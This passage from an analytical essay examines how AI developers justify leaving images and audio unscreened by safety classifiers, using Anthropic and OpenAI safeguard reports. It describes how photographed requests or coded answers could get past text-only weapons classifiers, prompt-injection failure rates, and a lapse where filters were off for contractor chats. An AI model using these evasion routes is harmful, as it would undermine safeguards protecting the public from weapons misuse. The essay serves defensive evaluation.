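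The table omits false alarms because they depend more on the guard and its threshold than on the product. False alarms would rule out blocking on any of the products that receive many images, given Llama Guard 4's launch figures and no second check.

Only the expenses app comes close to meeting all of the argument's premises. If one in a million of its images were harmful, a guard with 41 percent recall would have to check about 2.4 million receipts to catch one harmful image, at a cost of nearly $1,000 in computation alone. The employer also knows who uploaded each receipt. Screening only text is therefore reasonable for this app, as long as the app can't act on instructions printed on a receipt.

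## How providers and safety frameworks justify their coverage

An employer can defend text-only screening in an expenses app with a few numbers about receipts. The developer of a leading AI model has to defend its coverage for millions of strangers, and for harms as severe as biological weapons. Developers give four main kinds of reason for leaving something unchecked:

| Reason | What the developer claims | What would undermine it |
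|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The check would cost more than the harm it prevents | A cheaper check or a worse harm |
| Threat model | People who could do serious harm wouldn't get help this way | An attacker who needs less help or takes another route |
| Another layer | A different safeguard gives equivalent protection | Both safeguards miss the same inputs |
| Technical limits | No adequate check exists yet | Someone builds one |

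### Anthropic's case for its weapons safeguards

Anthropic published the fullest argument of this kind in its May 2025 safeguards report. The company had promised safeguards that would make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set no numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics on how often AI helps people build such weapons. It interpreted the promise as a commitment to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in their way.

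Anthropic rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to stop every attempt on the likely ones. It reasoned that this reading could require measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits" and take effort away from other safety work.

The argument depends mostly on the threat model, in which a non-expert needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would have to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in the field and still produces detailed answers, rather than a trick that works once. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic expected a highly effective,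 publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a single exchange could be enough for someone stuck on one step. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion to the safeguards report, gives this objection some support by describing weapons development as often having "one or more bottleneck steps". Anthropic also acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance. This matters for images because a person who is stuck may find it easier to photograph a problem than to describe it.

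### What the argument implies for images and audio

Anthropic doesn't treat images or audio separately in this argument, but its reasoning can be applied to them. An attacker will choose the easiest route. If $H_m$ is the effort needed to get dangerous help by sending requests in modality $m$, the obstacle that the attacker faces is

$$H = \min_m H_m$$

If a jailbreak takes 33 hours with typed requests but two hours (an invented figure) with photographed ones, an attacker needs only two hours, and better text classifiers won't increase that time. The same holds for audio in any product that accepts it. The threat model therefore gives no reason to exclude a modality that can carry the same requests. Anthropic cites a paper on adversarial images as one of three examples of work on publicly known jailbreaks.

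Photographed requests might still be hard to exploit without an image classifier, because another classifier still checks the model's answers. The coded answers that attackers obtained in tests by Cunningham and colleagues weaken this argument. An exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt, can use the prompt to recognise such answers. But if it reads only text and the prompt is a photo, it can check only the coded answer.

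A gap in the types of input a classifier covers could also last longer than an ordinary jailbreak. Anthropic can train an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though putting it into production can take days. But new training examples can't make a text-only classifier process photos. That would require a different design, which would take weeks to months under Anthropic's plan. Until then, the gap would be open every day, rather than one day in five to ten as with an ordinary jailbreak.

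#### Is an image check disproportionate?

Anthropic's own estimate of the expected damage from a catastrophe makes it hard to reject an image check over its computing cost. In a passage of its August 2026 Risk Report quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says that a 1 percent annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, cutting the annual probability by one in a million (0.0001 percentage points) would be worth $20 million a year.

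If a developer receives 10 billion images a year, checking them all at $396 per million costs about $4 million, which leaves $16 million to cover the harm from false alarms. If the guard wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the images, or 5 million harmless requests, the check is worth running as long as each false alarm does less than about $3.20 of harm.

Nobody can measure a reduction of one in a million, so this calculation can't settle the question, but it shows that false alarms are a more serious objection than computation. It also supports only a narrow check, such as Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, which covered only biological weapons. It wouldn't justify checking 10 billion images for insults.

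Anthropic has traded off security against false positives several times. When it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, but false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. For production, it chose smaller classifiers and a lower target for false positives than in the public challenge, and it warned that the result might be less robust. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later consulted experts, rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should allow, and retrained it to block fewer harmless requests. These are reasonable uses of proportionality because Anthropic measured or tested what it was giving up, and a developer that leaves images unchecked should be able to do the same.

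### The virology result

One of the tests Anthropic ran, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes images. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 72.3 percent of its prompts or the model's answers to them. They blocked 64.6 percent on WMDP, a text-only test of hazardous knowledge, and 100 percent on material from Anthropic's own trial of how much a model helps with planning a biological attack. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the two public tests, since both leave out the most dangerous material.

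The higher score on the test with pictures doesn't show that the classifiers handled pictures well, because the two tests use different questions and Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifiers received the pictures. A classifier that never processed an image could have reached 72.3 percent using only the typed part of the question or the text of the answer.

Anthropic could test this by running the classifiers twice on the same questions and model answers, once with the pictures and once with blank images. If the rate stayed at 72.3 percent, the pictures would be contributing nothing. It could also repeat the test with the typed questions turned into images, to find out whether photographed requests get past the classifiers.

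The evidence on jailbreaks has the same gap. Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases, and its classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the methods used an image.

### OpenAI's image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A safety model then checks the generator's inputs and finished pictures. This model accepts both text and images, so it also covers pictures that users upload for editing.

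This coverage is easier to justify than it would be in a chat product. OpenAI needs a guard that accepts images even if it doesn't screen uploads, because the output is an image. Using the same guard on uploads probably adds little to the cost of generating an image.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It ran the generator in its standard "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before making the picture.

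| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With the prompt check alone, OpenAI would have missed 23 percent of the forbidden pictures in instant mode and 52 percent in thinking mode. The final result is nearly the same in both modes because the thinking model produces far fewer forbidden pictures.

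These figures measure how well the checks catch pictures made by the generator. The system card shows that OpenAI also checks uploads, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the safety model catches harmful ones. Those may look quite different from generated pictures, such as a blurry photo or a scanned page.

#### Which harms the threat model leaves out

OpenAI also used a threat model to decide which catastrophic risks to cover. Its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI set the last two aside for Images 2.0 because an image model can't write and run code in a way that would enable them. This seems reasonable. The model can draw dense text, so it could presumably draw a page of code, but anyone who wanted code could get it more easily from a text model.

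For biology, OpenAI tested the model instead of making the same assumption. It tried to get the model to draw material, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. The expert found a few accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biology policy for images and applied it to all inputs and outputs.

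OpenAI tested the safety model on 772 images that broke this policy and found recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text safeguards, but it published neither figure. Even so, this is a good example of how to use a threat model, because OpenAI tested whether the modality could carry the harm and extended its coverage after finding that it could.

### When another safeguard fills the gap

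Anthropic exempts some trusted customers from its classifiers because their legitimate work requires it. For these customers, its 2025 standard required other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, to provide "equivalent levels of assurance". A company that relies on an output filter instead of an image check could likewise require the filter to provide as much assurance as the check would.

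Whether two safeguards are equivalent depends on how much the second catches of what the first misses, not just on average recall. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 allow this calculation. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image check missed, or 69 percent, compared with 77 percent of all forbidden pictures. In thinking mode, it caught 49 of the 107 that the image check missed, or 46 percent, compared with 48 percent overall. The two checks therefore fail almost independently, so they work well together. The prompt and answer checks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor seem to overlap much more in what they miss.

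The model's own refusals are a less stable substitute, because they can change with every version. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, though according to SecureBio, earlier test versions such as GPT-6 Astra hadn't behaved this way. A company that tested GPT-6 Astra and relied on its refusals instead of a separate check would have lost that protection just by switching to the early variant.

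An assistant that can send emails or move money still needs a check on its actions, even if the model resists hidden instructions in files so well that its developer sees no need to screen for them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold drop in failures. But if the failures were independent, an assistant that opened 100 malicious files would still have a 19 percent chance of following the instructions in at least one. OpenAI's average also doesn't separate instructions written as text from those inside pictures.

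### Technical limits that expire

Some gaps exist because nobody has a good enough tool. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had no classifier for new child abuse images, but it had one within about a year.

Other limits come from a product's contracts and system design, so they can last even when better guards become available. The companion report describes Anthropic's delayed monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints" and says it works somewhat differently on other companies' clouds.

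Providers can also cite cost and speed as reasons not to screen a modality, but both change quickly. Anthropic described the compute overhead of its first production classifiers as "moderate", but its later design, which uses a probe, needs far less compute, so an argument based on the first design would be out of date. A company that leaves a modality unchecked for technical reasons should record which tools it tested and when, and repeat the tests when it changes its model or a new guard comes out.

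### What the safety frameworks require

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The commitment doesn't mention images, audio or documents. It's also unclear whether the original classifiers processed images. If they didn't, a new system could match them without doing so either.

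Anthropic's policy comes closest to a rule on modality in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces". The developer will probably need to show that its safeguards are hard to get around reliably. That argument would fail if photographed requests got around them, so the recommendation implicitly covers images. But a developer can write the whole argument without mentioning images, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

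The 2025 standard had separate criteria for trusted users and for models that run on another company's systems. In response, Anthropic said its classifiers would be "consistent across environments". The standard had no separate criterion for modality, which would have forced the company to say whether its classifiers processed the pictures in the virology test.

Outside reviewers could naturally ask about images when they assess whether Anthropic's Risk Reports contain enough information to judge the risks. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and how well they work. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can also request a review.

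OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts from capabilities, and testing them can lead to safeguards for a particular modality. For example, OpenAI tested whether pictures from its image generator could provide dangerous help, and added safeguards on pictures because of the result. This approach works when the new modality is an output. When it is an input, a photo may get a request past the safeguards even if the model has no new dangerous capability. Capability tests won't reveal that, so testers would have to send the same requests to the complete system in each modality.

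The framework can also set the scope of safeguards by how a model is used. OpenAI says it requires safeguards even for internal use of GPT-6 Astra because the model can carry out cyberattacks. It applies these safeguards to all work in which the model uses tools. A rule like this covers new products automatically, without the updates that a list of products would need.

### What developers disclose about images

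The published results that involve images leave one important combination empty:

| Document | Result involving images | Tests the safeguards around the model? | Measures how well they catch harmful uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards report, 2025 | 72.3% of a virology test blocked | Yes | No, text and pictures aren't separated |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 96.1% and 87.5% of forbidden pictures caught | Yes | No, the model generated the pictures |
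| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Share of safe answers to image requests in four categories | No, only the model | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of safe answers on the same kind of test | No, only the model | No |

None of these results measures how often a safeguard catches a harmful photo that a user uploads. OpenAI also lists image tests for GPT-6.1 Terra and the October versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The model-safety chapter of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on vision but none on audio.

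The documents are organised by type of danger, which helps explain the empty column. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, starts with threat models, the first of which cover biology and chemistry. Readers know where to look to find out how well OpenAI protects against biological misuse, but they have to piece together how it handles photos.

Developers could fill the column without much work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues needed only 100 harmful requests, each sent once as text and once as a picture, to show that two guards had no effect on pictures. A developer could run a similar test on its complete system, add a spoken version, and publish the share of requests blocked in each form without revealing the requests themselves. It should also send harmless requests in the same forms to count false alarms.

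### A surface missing from the list

Even a detailed argument for a safeguard can fail if it leaves out part of the traffic. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

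The gap was in a product surface rather than a modality. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent the traffic for review. Mowshowitz points out that the scale and duration of such mistakes matter as much as the mistakes themselves.

The failure also undermined a second layer of the argument, user vetting. In February 2026, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its safeguards and rated the risk from known types of weapons as "very low but not negligible". The contractors in effect had the same exemption, but outside vendors had vetted them, often too loosely to stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that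 time to low.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had promised to keep an inventory of its models across different surfaces and to test regularly that the safeguards worked consistently on all of them. The contractor platforms were probably easy to overlook because Anthropic didn't sell them. But the danger depended on who could use the model and what it would answer, not on whether the users were customers.

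#### How much harm did it do?

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent through the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

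This is fairly reassuring, but less than it may seem. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so someone could have spread dozens of questions over many short conversations. Anthropic also acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example testing the models. That person's transcripts would have looked like ordinary test work, and staff read only 30 transcripts of that kind. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged ones, as many as about 36 of the 378 could have been real misuse and staff would still have had a 5 percent chance of finding none.

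Anthropic drew a broader lesson, that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar gaps it doesn't know about. This also affects how to read a figure for effective coverage. If a company calculates that its checks catch a share $E_{\text{known}}$ of harmful inputs on the surfaces and modalities it has listed, and a share $q$ of all harmful inputs arrives through those, the true figure is

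$$E = q \, E_{\text{known}}$$

If effective coverage is 90 percent for the routes on the list, but 5 percent of harmful inputs arrive some other way, overall coverage is about 86 percent. It falls further if attackers find the unlisted routes and switch to them.

#### Finding what the list leaves out

To find such a gap, a company needs a check that doesn't depend on its list. Mowshowitz recommends one for a different problem, monitoring what AI models do inside Anthropic. He would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems, so that no area is completely exempt. The same idea works for inputs if the company takes the sample where the model runs. The setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers could also have turned off any sampling done inside the screening system.

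The company can also check its coverage by comparing the number of exchanges the model processes with the number of verdicts its guards return. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the number of verdicts would have been zero. For images, the company should count only verdicts on the picture itself. Otherwise, if a product processed a million photos and its guard returned a million verdicts on the accompanying text, the totals would match even though nothing had checked the photos.
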